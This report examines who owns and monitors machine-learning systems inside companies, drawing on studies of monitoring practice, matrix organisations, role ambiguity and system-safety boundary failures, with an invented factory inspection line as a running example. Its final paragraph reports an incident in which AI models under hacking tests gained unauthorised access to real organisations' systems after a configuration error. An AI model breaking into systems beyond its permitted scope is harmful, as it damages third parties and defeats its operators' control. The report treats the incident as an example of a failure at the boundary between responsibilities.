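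*Uncovering Community Smells in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Annunziata, Lambiase and colleagues, 2025) statistically tested some of Mailach and Siegmund's explanations. A "community smell" is a recurring pattern of poor cooperation, such as a silo whose members communicate with outsiders through only one or two people. The researchers interviewed five developers, then asked 150 software engineers, data scientists and others how much they agreed with statements about their experience of teamwork. They used the answers to test 25 predicted links between causes, smells, effects and remedies.

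Eleven of the links were statistically significant, but four of those were in the opposite direction from the prediction. Teams had more conflict where people understood less of each other's work, with a coefficient of 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Using different tools and terminology, which Mailach and Siegmund had considered a major cause of painful handovers, was not significantly linked to conflict. This may mean that different working cultures do little harm when people understand each other's jobs. But the survey measured the clash of cultures with only one question, so it could easily have missed an effect.

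The results on silos are harder to interpret. The researchers predicted more silos where teams lacked contact, and fewer where a mediator understood both roles. They present the results as support for both predictions, but the two coefficients are both positive (0.28 and 0.24), so at least one contradicts its prediction. Four of the five statements that measured silos described good cooperation, so the direction of the results also depends on how the researchers scored the answers.

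The survey found no significant link between silos and either cross-functional teams or pairing data scientists with engineers. It measured whether people thought these remedies would help and did not compare companies that had tried them with companies that had not, so the result does not show that the remedies fail.

*How Do Communities of ML-Enabled Systems Smell?*, a 2025 study by the same group (Annunziata, Lambiase and colleagues), used an automated tool to look for community smells in 188 open-source ML projects. The tool found the "prima donna effect", a pattern of superior and uncooperative behaviour, in 92.6% of them, and the effect was strongly correlated with silos. Open-source projects lack the departments and reporting lines of a company, so this is weak evidence about job assignments, but it suggests that teams can have trouble cooperating even without a matrix. The paper also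 cites interviews by Busquim and colleagues, in which software engineers and data scientists again described ambiguous roles and inadequate documentation.

Mailach and Siegmund left open whether their anti-patterns are specific to ML or common to all software development. Azamnouri and colleagues compared ML job advertisements with 500 for software engineers and found that employers asked for collaboration and communication skills about equally often in both. This is a small clue that the anti-patterns may be common to both, since employers apparently regard cooperation as a general need. Employers put more emphasis on presenting work to an audience in the ML advertisements, and on team practices in the others.

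Products built on large language models, which generate text in reply to instructions, change the handovers more because a company can use a model that a supplier has already trained. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who write instructions for existing models and integrate them into products. Only three were data scientists. The others were researchers, designers, software engineers and marketing staff. They had to judge qualities that are often hard to define and that depend on how people will use the product, so a single accuracy figure may not be enough to show whether the product is ready.

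This makes it more important to decide who judges the outputs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team at a centre with an educational mission for 12 weeks. Developers and teaching experts decided together which criteria to add, revise or drop, where to set the thresholds, and how closely their ratings should agree. They also had to decide when a language model could grade the outputs and when a human expert should. The development team had only three members, which probably made these discussions easier to arrange. In a matrix company, the experts may work for another department, like the inspectors on the invented line, so somebody would need the authority to ask for their time.

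## Who watches the system after release?

A company may take a long time to notice that nobody is watching an ML system after release, because many faults give no obvious sign. It usually notices sooner if nobody has built the model or connected it to the product, because it then has nothing to release. Where companies monitor their ML systems, each team tends to watch its own part. Teams often detect that something has changed but have more trouble finding out why, especially when the cause lies in another team's part.

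### The steps of monitoring

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature, mostly preprints and tool websites. It divides monitoring into six steps: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. On the invented inspection line, the knowledge and authority these steps require are spread across several departments.

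Monitoring starts with choosing what to measure and what counts as normal. The factory could track the brightness of its images, the share of parts it rejects and the number of defects customers report. Each measure needs a threshold that triggers an alert, such as a doubling in the share of rejected parts. Setting thresholds takes both data scientists, who know how to calculate these figures, and plant staff, who know the consequences of a missed crack. A more sensitive threshold catches faults earlier but produces more false alarms, so someone with authority over cost and safety has to decide how to balance the two. In the reviewed sources, people choose the measures mostly by hand, with some help from software in setting baselines and thresholds.

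Next, engineers add code that records what the system receives, what it predicts and what happens afterwards. The data platform group already stores the images, and the production software team can log the scores. Complaints about cracked parts probably go to the sales department. Anyone who wants to compare all three needs permission to read other departments' records and help from their engineers.

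Software does most of the detection, for instance by measuring how far today's scores differ from last month's. Setting this up takes statistical knowledge because the figures also vary by chance. Suppose the model correctly rejects 49 of each day's 50 defective parts and wrongly rejects 50 good ones, 99 in all. An ageing lamp then cuts the correct rejections to 45, for a total of 95. If rejections occur independently, the daily total varies by about 10 (the square root of 99) through chance, so nobody would notice a drop of four on any one day. The average over *n* days varies by about 10/√*n*, so the team would need about 25 days of figures before the drop reached twice the random variation. A direct check on brightness would show the change much sooner, but the data scientists would have to know that lamps age to think of adding one.

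Alerts are easy to automate, but the company still has to decide who receives them and whether that person must put other work aside to respond.

Finding the cause may involve every department. A rise in rejected parts could come from a lamp, a software update, a new metal supplier or a real fault in the casting process. People do most of this work by hand, reading logs and comparing groups of cases. Each department can investigate its own part, but someone needs the authority to ask all of them to do so.

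The last step is to respond to the problem. The production software team can restore an earlier version, the data scientists can retrain the model, and the plant can return to manual inspection. The automatic responses in Naveed and colleagues' review are mainly retraining models and blocking unacceptable output from text generators. These responses usually follow fixed rules, whatever the cause. Automatic retraining could adapt the inspection model to dark images when the better response is a new lamp, which only the sensor department can install.

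### How many companies monitor at all?

The interviews at 28 organisations described in the previous section provide a baseline from about five years ago. Only 11 collected any telemetry, the data that a running system sends back about its operation. Large technology companies were the most likely to collect it. Participants elsewhere considered monitoring difficult, had no standard process for it or were unaware that they could test a product in use. Companies often had not planned this testing or assigned anyone to do it.

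The product or operations team was responsible for collecting telemetry, and the model team could not always see the data. Four participants relied on the product team to tell them about problems. Others said that product and operations staff did not know enough data science to give useful feedback. A problem could therefore go unrecognised even though one team had the evidence and another had the knowledge to interpret it.

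Monitoring looks much more common in a later survey, which Hira Naveed also led. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitored ML systems in use. Across the whole sample, 47% used automated techniques, 19% monitored manually and 9% relied on user feedback.

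These figures do not show that monitoring has doubled since the interviews, because the survey counted people instead of organisations. Someone who monitors one system and neglects four others could still answer yes. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues summarise, found that most models in production had no monitoring.

Participants in the 2025 survey also estimated how long it took to identify and fix a problem. 60% reported two days or less, most of the others reported three to five days, and 12% reported more than a week. These estimates cover only problems that someone eventually found, so they exclude silent failures that are still running.

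### Each team checks its own part

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who checks what. It draws on seven focus groups with 37 participants at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Three of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees. Participants placed their own system on a poster that showed its main parts, then described how they had noticed and investigated particular incidents and what had caused them.

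Four of the seven groups described a clear division of work. Data engineering teams checked the tables they produced for missing values, duplicates or numbers outside the expected range. ML teams checked what reached the model and what came out of it. Six groups tracked changes in the model's predictions as a general warning of trouble anywhere earlier in the system. In some companies, business analysts also watched the decisions based on the predictions, such as which transactions to block.

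Monitoring duties did exist in these companies, but a fault in one team's part of the system often became visible in another's. Data problems were the most common type of failure, reported by six groups, and the ML team might notice them only through their effects. One practitioner saw the number of predictions fall sharply and discovered that an input from an earlier stage had been arriving empty.

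Four groups said that missing signals made such problems hard to assess. If the predictions change but nobody checked the data as it passed between teams, the ML team cannot tell whether the cause is a fault or a real change in customers' behaviour. A data team, in turn, may find an unusual number of missing values but be unable to see whether they affect any decisions. One participant wanted checks at every interface before the data moved on. On the inspection line, the sensor department would record the state of its lamps, and the data scientists would be able to read the record.

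More checks also produce more false alarms. One group reduced them by combining signals, so that a rise in missing values triggered an alarm only if the predictions shifted at the same time. This works well when one team can see both figures. In a company that divides the checks among teams, as these companies did, somebody first has to bring the figures together.

Software also cannot easily distinguish harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. A sales campaign or a holiday can alter the data as much as a broken program can, and ML teams often had to ask an analyst what had caused a change. One group described retraining a model on data from a temporary event. After the event ended, the model performed worse because it had learned a pattern that no longer existed. An analyst who knew about the event could have warned the team if someone had asked before the retraining.

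In five of the groups, people knew what counted as a wrong output, but most of that knowledge was not written down. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, because colleagues reported any output that looked odd. Two groups also described disagreements about the standard. Data scientists might accept a model whose predictions matched the true rate of an event in the population, while business staff might reject it because it triggered too many or too few actions. Someone has to decide which standard applies, as in the semiconductor company's dispute over marked defects.

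Leest and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not examine dashboards, alert settings or incident records. The participants were 17 data scientists, 15 ML engineers, three platform engineers and two business staff. None described themselves as a data engineer, so the description of how work is divided comes from the people who receive the data. Data teams might say they had offered checks that nobody used, or that nobody had told them what the model needed.

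### Two faults that took a long time to find

One group wrote a step that joined and filtered data. After a few months, the group noticed that one of the filters was excluding a quarter of the data. The program had run normally and produced a smaller table that still looked valid.

Counting the rows before and after each step could have revealed the loss. Another group found a similar fault quickly by using a dependency graph, a diagram that shows how each table is made from earlier ones. Its members saw the number of samples fall and checked the filters one by one until they found the cause. Such a graph helps only when someone has a reason to look at it. Only two of the seven groups had one, produced automatically by their software. The second was the group whose fault lasted for months, although it may not have had the graph at the time.

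The speaker called the faulty filter one of "our" filters, and nothing in the account suggests that two teams disagreed about who was responsible for it. The incident is therefore better evidence that a check was missing than that the filter had no owner.

In the other incident, a model at a financial technology company began to produce more false positives. The team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" looking for the cause. Someone had changed a setting in the program that brought in the source data, and the effect had passed through several stages before it reached the predictions. The company had a record of the change, but participants said that nothing automatically compared when changes were made with when the predictions shifted.

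Of the seven groups, Leest and colleagues rated only this one as advanced in monitoring. Its established tools detected the symptom but not the cause. The cause was hard to find partly because different teams managed decision rules before, after and between the models, and no one had a complete picture of how they fitted together. Five of the seven groups lacked such an overview and traced faults by hand. Leest and colleagues do not say which team changed the setting. If it was another team, a message to the model's owners might have saved most of the two weeks.

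### What monitoring tools and research leave out

The literature on monitoring is split, much as the teams are. Naveed and colleagues' review divides an ML-enabled system into five layers: data preparation, the model's inputs and outputs, the steps taken by AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out), the computing infrastructure, and the application and business around the system. None of the 94 sources it reviewed covered all five layers, and only eight covered four.

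No source covered all five layers, but this matters less than how few covered four, because only some generative AI systems have an agent layer. The inspection line has four layers at most. Most sources focused on the model alone or on the model and its data. A company can combine several tools to cover the rest, but then someone has to connect their results.

The review also counts how many sources reported each of 19 challenges and how many offered a method or tool that dealt with at least part of it. The counts are separate, so a source can offer a method or tool for a challenge it does not report. The table lists eight of the 19 challenges.

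| Challenge | Sources reporting it | Sources offering some help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a fault across components | 31 | A few |
| Organisational and skill gaps | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between aims, such as wider coverage and lower cost | 19 | 9 |
| Correct answers that arrive late or never | 15 | 8 |
| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
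| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Connecting tools to existing systems | 7 | 11 |

Only some of the 30 sources in the second row complain about unclear ownership, because the category also includes isolated teams and a lack of skills. The review does not count the three problems separately. The ten sources that offer help mostly provide simpler dashboards, documentation and process descriptions, which make monitoring easier for people with less expertise. The reviewers still list how to divide duties and hand over work between teams as an open problem.

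About two thirds of the 260 mentions of challenges came from papers and websites presenting a method or tool. People presenting a method or tool have a reason to emphasise problems it can solve, so the ranking may not match what practitioners experience. The review is useful for comparing problems, but it does not independently confirm Leest and colleagues' focus groups, the 2025 survey, or the interviews at 28 organisations, because it includes all three.

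### Are tools, labels and cost the real limits?

Unclear ownership may matter less than the practical difficulty of monitoring. On this view, companies would monitor their systems properly if the tools were easier to use, the correct answers needed to check predictions arrived sooner and the work cost less.

The 2025 survey offers the best support for this. It included an open question about the challenges of monitoring, which about 31 participants (34%) answered. Naveed and colleagues grouped the answers into four themes: extra work and running costs (40%), set-up and configuration (31%), integration with existing systems (21%), and data quality and availability (8%). Ownership was not a theme, although participants could have raised it. Working with other team members appeared only as one of several difficulties in setting up monitoring.

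The sample may have made ownership problems less visible. Two thirds of the participants worked in teams of ten or fewer, where it is easier to know who does what. Only 1% were data engineers. Respondents may also have thought mainly of tools, since the questionnaire had just asked which ones they used.

Late or missing labels were a minor concern in the survey but a larger one in the focus groups. Four of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups had trouble recording what happened after a prediction. Some waited too long for feedback, and one product had no way for customers to give it. A system's own actions can also hide whether a prediction was right. If a bank blocks a payment because a model classifies it as fraudulent, the bank may never learn whether it was legitimate. Some groups dealt with this by making predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them, then observing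 what happened. Others could not, because of regulations or because a mistake would have been too expensive.

The inspection line shows how much work it can take to obtain labels, whoever owns the system. At the original miss rate, the model accepts about 9,900 parts a day, one of them defective. An inspector who checked 200 of these at random each day would find a missed defect about once every 50 days. Even after the lamp had aged and the model missed five a day, the inspector would find one only about every ten days. Checking parts with scores just below the rejection threshold would probably be more efficient, but it would miss defective parts that scored far below it.

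But an owner could decide whether to pay for the inspector. Several problems that seem technical depend on such decisions. A threshold produces too many alerts partly because nobody has decided how many false alarms are acceptable. A data team may also have little reason to build a check for the model team, just as it may have little reason to supply it with data. That could be seen as a problem of cost or of ownership, and the studies do not separate the two.

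Lack of guidance is another possible cause. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes participants' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. People who do not know what good monitoring looks like will struggle to divide the work sensibly, even if they are willing to do it.

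The benefit of better tools is also uncertain. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. People in the survey still struggled with declining model performance even though many tools exist to track it. Naveed and colleagues could not determine whether the reason was cost, immature tools or lack of awareness.

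No study has compared companies that use similar tools but assign monitoring differently, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes. Tools and labels seem to matter most for how soon a team can detect a fault in its own part of the system, such as the filter that removed a quarter of the data. Ownership probably matters more when another team may have caused the fault. Better software could have matched the changed setting to the shift in predictions within minutes, but someone would still have needed access to both teams' records and the authority to have the setting changed back.

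## Does the matrix structure cause the confusion?

A matrix probably makes it more likely that no department takes on a piece of work, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause of unclear ownership. People in startups and software companies describe similar confusion, and two ML projects inside one company can turn out very differently. Research on matrix organisations suggests that having two bosses does less harm than not knowing what the job is or which boss has more influence. Most of that research predates modern ML, though, and it concerns developing products rather than looking after them once they are in use.

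### What the semiconductor researchers claim

Azamnouri and colleagues accept that the matrix gives the semiconductor company flexibility, because each project can draw on people with the right expertise. But they argue that it also diffuses accountability and makes ownership unclear. Departments see little of each other's work and project teams keep changing, so people lose track of who can do what and who is already doing it. They call these problems "structurally rooted in the organizational form itself".

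But they also conclude that the trouble comes from not defining responsibilities for each project. If so, the company can keep the matrix and settle the duties when a project starts, whereas it would have to reorganise if the structure itself were at fault.

Older writing on the matrix contains the same disagreement. The Project Management Institute's *Shifting gears to matrix* distinguishes two kinds of criticism. Some critics doubt the whole idea because, without a single chain of command, responsibility disperses and accountability becomes extremely hard to establish. Others object only to the way managers introduce and run it. Goold and Campbell are closer to the second group. Their 2003 article, as summarised in Global Integration's *Matrix Monday*, argues that managers often find a matrix confusing because roles are unclear, and that defined roles and responsibilities are a key requirement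 for making one work.

Both sides can be right. In a simple hierarchy, staff can take an unassigned task to the boss they share. On the invented inspection line, nobody has the job of warning the data scientists about new lamps. If all four groups reported to the plant manager, they could settle it in one short meeting. In the weak matrix, the lowest-level manager with authority over both the sensor department and the data scientists may be several levels higher and may never hear about the lamps. A matrix may therefore need explicitly assigned duties more than a simple hierarchy does.

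Azamnouri and colleagues acknowledge that role confusion is also common in software companies, but say the matrix structure amplifies it. They had no comparison company, so they cannot tell from their interviews how much the matrix adds.

According to Stuckenbruck, aerospace companies adopted the matrix because their top managers wanted a single source of information and a single point of responsibility for each project, and a project manager could be both. This arrangement suits a project that ends when the product is finished, but it suits an ML system less well.

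### Which boss has the influence?

Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, measured how project managers and department heads shared power and how well their projects performed. They surveyed engineers and scientists at ten US organisations: two government laboratories, three non-profit firms and five companies in aerospace, electronics and consumer goods. More than 2,000 people on 201 project teams responded. Katz and Allen analysed the 104 teams in which at least a quarter of the members formally reported to both a project manager and a separate department head.

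These members rated whether the project manager or the department head had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, the choice of people for the project, and the running of the wider organisation. The scale ran from 1 (the project manager dominates) to 7 (the department head dominates). Katz and Allen averaged the answers for each team and called an average between 3.5 and 4.5 balanced. Senior managers separately rated each project's performance on a five-point scale, typically with four or five managers per project.

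Project managers and department heads rarely had equal influence. Project managers had more influence over the details of the work in more than half of the projects, but department heads had more influence over pay and promotion in almost 80%. The two had equal influence in the wider organisation in only 13%. Katz and Allen call a company a "paper matrix" if its chart shows two equal bosses but its staff believe that only one of them counts.

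A paper matrix could easily leave an ML system neglected. Suppose the inspection line's software team asks a data scientist to spend two days checking an old model, but her department head, who decides her next promotion, wants her on a new project. She may agree that the check is important and still not do it, even if she is formally responsible for it.

Projects did best when the two managers shared influence inside the project and the project manager had more influence outside it. Projects whose managers had equal influence in the wider organisation did worst, although Katz and Allen had expected balance to work best both inside and outside the project. They suggest that staff can cope with two bosses inside a project if it is clear which of them connects the project to the rest of the organisation and can obtain resources for it.

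A successful project might also make its manager influential, which would reverse cause and effect. Katz and Allen therefore looked separately at managers who had spent less than two years on their projects and so had little time to build a reputation. The pattern was the same, with average performance of 3.56 where the project manager had more outside influence, 3.22 where the department head did and 3.07 where they were equal. This makes the reverse explanation less likely, but senior managers may have given the most promising projects to people who were already well connected.

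The study's result about influence over technical details is less certain than its other results. The version published in 1985 used a somewhat different sample and reached a different result, so it is unclear whether balance is best there.

The study supports the view that how a company runs its matrix matters, but it cannot show whether the same projects would have done better without one, because the researchers excluded the teams that had no matrix, about half of the 201. The senior managers were also rating development projects, so a team could earn a high score for delivering an excellent product on time even if it left nobody to look after the product.

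### Why companies keep the matrix

Katz and Allen describe a matrix as an attempt to balance two pressures. Project managers want to get a product out on time and within budget, while department heads want it to be technically good and up to date. If the project side becomes too strong, the company may cut corners on quality and gradually lose its technical ability. If the departments become too strong, engineers keep improving the product and deliver it late, perhaps with more sophisticated but less proven technology.

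They make a similar argument about assigning staff. If project managers alone decided who worked where, the best staff could go to high-priority projects, leaving the many smaller ones to fail. Department heads deciding alone might not know what each project needed.

Thomas Allen later described the dilemma more generally. According to GlobalSpec's *The Engineering Firm's Dilemma*, he saw innovation as a process that connects developing technology with developing market needs. A company can organise itself to keep up with either, but has trouble doing both at once. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare turn this into a rule for choosing a structure. Departments suit work in which knowledge changes quickly, because specialists learn from colleagues in the same field. Project teams suit work whose parts depend closely on one another, because people need to coordinate every day. According to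 the slides, companies focus on a third factor, how long people stay on a project, and usually ignore the other two.

ML scores high on both of the main factors. Its methods change within months, which favours a department of data scientists. A project team also suits ML because the model, its data and the surrounding software depend on each other so closely that a new lamp can spoil the predictions. Companies therefore have a good reason to use a matrix for ML, even though these same features make unclear ownership harmful.

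Another reason is that specialists are scarce. Suppose the invented manufacturer has six data scientists and nine products that use ML. If it abolished the matrix and assigned each data scientist to one product, at least three products would have nobody who understood the model. If some data scientists still worked on several products, they would have several product leaders to satisfy, which is much the same problem as before.

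McKinsey's *Revisiting the matrix organization* reports that a Gallup survey of US workers also found some advantages for people in matrices, particularly in collaboration.

### Two bosses or an unclear job?

The same Gallup survey found that employees in matrices felt less clear about what others expected of them than employees outside matrices did. This supports Azamnouri and colleagues' claim fairly directly. But people in matrices may have more complicated jobs, which would be harder to define under any structure. Gallup's broad definition of a matrixed employee also makes the comparison harder to interpret.

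Psychologists use the term role ambiguity for uncertainty about what one's job requires and where it ends. If an employee notices a monitoring task that neither of their two bosses has mentioned, they may not know whether it is their job. Psychologists distinguish this from role conflict, in which different people make incompatible demands, such as contradictory orders from two bosses.

Researchers have studied both for decades. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) pooled results from earlier studies, covering 169 samples totaling 35,265 employees. The results are correlations, which are negative when performance falls as the problem grows. The figures below are corrected for imprecise questionnaires and ratings.

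| How the studies measured performance | Correlation with role ambiguity | Correlation with role conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All measures combined | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Employees' own ratings | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Supervisors' ratings | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Objective measures, such as sales | −0.17 | −0.08 |

Role ambiguity has a stronger association than role conflict in every row. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that people can handle conflicting demands by negotiating priorities with those who make them, but have fewer ways to cope when they don't know what the job requires. Tubre and Collins (2000) had found a similar pattern in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, with correlations of −0.21 for ambiguity and −0.07 for conflict.

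A newer meta-analysis by Sawhney and colleagues (2026) covers 515 studies and nearly 788,000 participants. According to Perspectives on Leadership's *Not all workplace stress is created equal*, role ambiguity accounted for more than 80% of the variation that the study's three stressors together explained in task performance and in helpful behaviour beyond the job description. Its share of the total variation is smaller. Role conflict was more strongly linked to burnout and to plans to leave the company. A matrix with clear duties but bosses who disagree could therefore still do harm, for example by driving away the only data scientist who understands an old model.

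These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that having two bosses is itself the problem. They fit better with the view that companies fail to say what each person must do. They also suggest that the average effect is modest. Squaring −0.24 gives about 0.06, so role ambiguity is associated with roughly 6% of the variation in performance. The strength of the link varied widely between settings, and Gilboa and colleagues estimate that the true correlation is between about −0.44 and −0.04 in most of them.

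The effect of a matrix on performance through role ambiguity would be smaller still. Suppose, for illustration, that working in a matrix has a correlation of 0.3 with role ambiguity. If the structure affected performance only through ambiguity, the correlation between matrix work and performance would be 0.3 × −0.24, or about −0.07. This assumes the associations are causal, but people who perform badly may also receive less guidance or blame their results on unclear instructions.

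A more basic limitation of the meta-analyses is that they measure whether individuals understand their own jobs, and tasks around an ML system can have no owner even when everyone understands theirs. On the inspection line, the sensor department knows it must maintain the lamps, and the software team knows it must keep the program running. Both could report clear duties on a questionnaire even if nobody was monitoring the model.

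### Two projects in one fashion company

*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, a field study from Stanford, gives closer evidence because it compares two projects within one company. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed a team of AI developers for four years at a large multinational fashion company they call Weave. They do not describe Weave as a matrix company, but its developers had a problem like the one at the semiconductor company. The developers built tools to improve other departments' work and needed to learn from the people who did that work, such as store managers, retail finance managers and the staff who allocate stock, but they had no formal authority to make these people meet them.

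The experts had good reasons to keep their distance from the developers. The researchers point out that such experts are not obliged to give developers their time, may find it hard to put their practical knowledge into words, and may fear that a tool built on that knowledge will replace them. Developers who complain to an expert's manager can make matters worse, because the expert may see the complaint as unfair.

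The same developers nevertheless succeeded in one of two projects and failed in the other. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to three conditions:

- It was clear which group had charge of the work that the tool was meant to improve.
- That work was a central part of the experts' jobs, not a side task.
- The experts all did it in much the same way.

When these conditions held, developers could find the right people, and the knowledge they needed was concentrated in one place. Otherwise, developers had trouble telling who the experts were, and each expert had only part of the knowledge.

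The inspection line would probably do well on the second condition, because judging castings is the inspectors' main job. It might do badly on the third if inspectors on different shifts disagree about shallow scratches. The data scientists could then interview one willing inspector at length and still build a model that half the others considered wrong.

The developers at Weave lacked authority over the experts in both projects, and the team was the same, so neither lack of authority nor the developers' ability can by itself explain the different results. The first condition, clear duties, made a difference even though the developers remained in a separate group, which gives some support to Azamnouri and colleagues' qualification. But three conditions varied between only two projects, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. It also concerns learning from experts while building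 a tool, and does not settle who should look after the tool later.

### Other explanations

A shortage of specialists, which Azamnouri and colleagues also mention, could produce much of the confusion even without a matrix structure. A company with a conventional hierarchy and too few data scientists would also have to give each of them several jobs. If the shortage is the main cause, hiring more specialists would help, but hiring them without dividing the work would make the confusion worse.

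Some of the difficulty comes from ML itself, because a model depends on data that other people produce for their own purposes, however the company is organised. In the interviews at 28 organisations, model teams had trouble even with public datasets, which a company cannot bring under its control by reorganising. Putting the data and model teams under one manager could help when the data comes from a single source, but a model that uses sales, sensor and complaint records would need most of the company to report to that manager.

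Weak bargaining power is harder to separate from the structure. Teams that need data can have little bargaining power in any company with departments, and a matrix could even help by giving a project leader a recognised claim on people's time. A weak matrix gives the leader little claim, because the department decides whether to grant requests. *Lost in the Matrix* (2021), by the consulting firm Vantage Partners, repeats an old joke that in a matrix everyone can say no and no one can say yes. The firm has an interest in such difficulties, but the joke describes the inspection line's labelling problem quite well, because the plant can refuse to lend its inspectors and the project leader cannot approve the loan.

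Inexperience may be another cause. Engineers have had decades to work out who designs, tests and maintains a mechanical part, and new employees learn the arrangement without anyone explaining it. The participants in the semiconductor study, by contrast, had little experience of MLOps. Managers who have never heard of drift cannot assign anyone to watch for it. If inexperience is the main cause, the confusion should fade as companies run more models, even if they keep the matrix. Complaints persisted between 2021 and 2026, which is slight evidence against this, but the later ones come from different companies, some of which had only recently started running models.

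Company size is only a rough test, but the available evidence suggests that structure is not the main cause of the confusion. If it were, large companies should have the least clear arrangements, because they have more departments and more reason to use a matrix. But in Nahar and colleagues' interviews, large technology companies were the most likely to collect telemetry, and the three large industrial companies that Faubel and Schmid studied all had dedicated MLOps teams.

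The matrix structure could still contribute to the confusion. Large technology companies have more specialists, more money and longer experience with ML, any of which could outweigh the effect of a complicated structure. The studies do not report which of these companies used a matrix. The semiconductor company is large and global, so size alone evidently does not make duties clear.

Shortages, dependence on other people's data, weak bargaining power and inexperience can all leave work without an owner, even in companies without a matrix. The matrix seems most clearly to cause the problem when a temporary project builds something that needs permanent care, because the project leader's claim on people's time ends with the project. A company can avoid this by having people report to the head of a permanent product, instead of a project leader, as their second boss. That person would still be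 there when the system later needed maintenance.

### What comparison would separate the causes?

None of the ML studies compares matrix and non-matrix companies that do similar work. A useful comparison would vary the structure and the definition of duties separately. Researchers could take ten tasks, such as labelling images and deciding when to retrain, and ask each group who owns each one. They would count a task as owned only if every group named the same person or team, and that person or team agreed.

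Here are some invented results, as the average number of tasks out of ten with an agreed owner:

| | Duties left undefined | Duties defined at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated team | 6 | 9 |
| Matrix | 3 | 8 |

In this example, the matrix structure causes the loss of three tasks when nobody defines the duties, but only one when somebody does. Azamnouri and colleagues' claim and their qualification would both be correct, because most of the structure's harm would come from undefined duties. If the bottom row were 3 and 4 instead, defining duties would hardly help, and the company would have good reason to reorganise. If the two rows were the same, the cause would be something else.

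However, companies with the most complicated products may be the most likely to adopt a matrix, and they would have more trouble assigning work under any structure. Researchers could reduce this selection bias by following one company through a reorganisation, especially if some divisions changed a year before others and the later ones served as a comparison. They would also have to record how many specialists each project had, how long its staff had worked with ML and who supplied the data.

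Researchers could run two smaller studies inside a single matrix company. The first would compare its ML projects with its ordinary software projects. If duties were equally unclear in both, the likelier cause would be the structure or the company's general habits. If they were unclear only in the ML projects, the likelier causes would be the data, the shortage of specialists or inexperience. The second study would randomly assign some new ML projects to define their duties at the start, while the rest carried on as usual. This would directly test whether a company can fix the problem without giving up the matrix, and it would take little more than a few meetings per project. The researchers would have to return after the projects had closed, because a model's owner may be clear to everyone during development but have moved to another department by the time the model starts to fail.

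## Does unclear ownership make products less safe or reliable?

Unclear ownership probably makes products less safe or reliable, mainly by letting faults last longer, but most of the evidence comes from outside machine learning. Safety researchers have described accidents in which two groups each left a task to the other. Studies of ordinary software at Microsoft found more failures in components that many people had changed, although the link was much weaker in open-source projects. Investigators of two well-known corporate failures partly blamed a lack of ownership, along with poor judgement and missing knowledge.

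### Where two controllers meet

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how whole organisations prevent or cause accidents. In this field, a controller is any person, group or program that keeps a process within safe limits. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treat an accident as inadequate control at each level of the organisation around it, not just as the mistake of the last person to act.

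Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied accidents at work, argued in 1987 that accidents are most likely where two controllers' areas meet or overlap. Nancy Leveson built on this in *Engineering a Safer World*, in a section on coordination among controllers. At a boundary, each controller may assume that the other will act. Leplat's example was a steelworks with frequent accidents where its blast furnace and transport departments met. Transport workers relied on a signal to know the state of the furnace. The signal had broken, and each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

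In an overlap, both controllers act and their actions conflict. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend, while the automatic warning system on board issued a command to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended. The other crew also descended, following their own warning system, and the aircraft collided.

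The accident that Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed also involved a problem at the boundary between two people's responsibilities. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. In a radar aircraft, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The first controller did not hand the helicopters over to the second when they entered the zone.

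The loss of a US military satellite in 1999 is closer to a machine learning failure because the program ran as written and the fault was in the data. An engineer had entered a constant with the decimal point in the wrong place, and the rocket left the satellite in a useless orbit. Several groups had tested the software, but none had used the actual flight data because each assumed that another group would.

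On the invented inspection line, a boundary problem could occur if the sensor department updated the cameras and assumed that the data scientists would check the model, while the data scientists assumed that somebody would warn them of an update. An overlap problem could follow if both groups noticed that the images had become darker, and the sensor department brightened the lamps on the same day that the data scientists adjusted the software to brighten the images. Either correction would have worked alone, but together they would make the images too bright, and the model might reject hundreds of good parts.

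Leplat's colleague Jean-Marie Faverge suggested that the risk also grows with the number of management levels between two groups and the manager they share. A weak matrix can have several such levels.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability, all built by the same outside partner, in which the company's Claude AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner. This resembles Leplat's boundary pattern, although such a misunderstanding can also happen when everyone knows who should check the connection.

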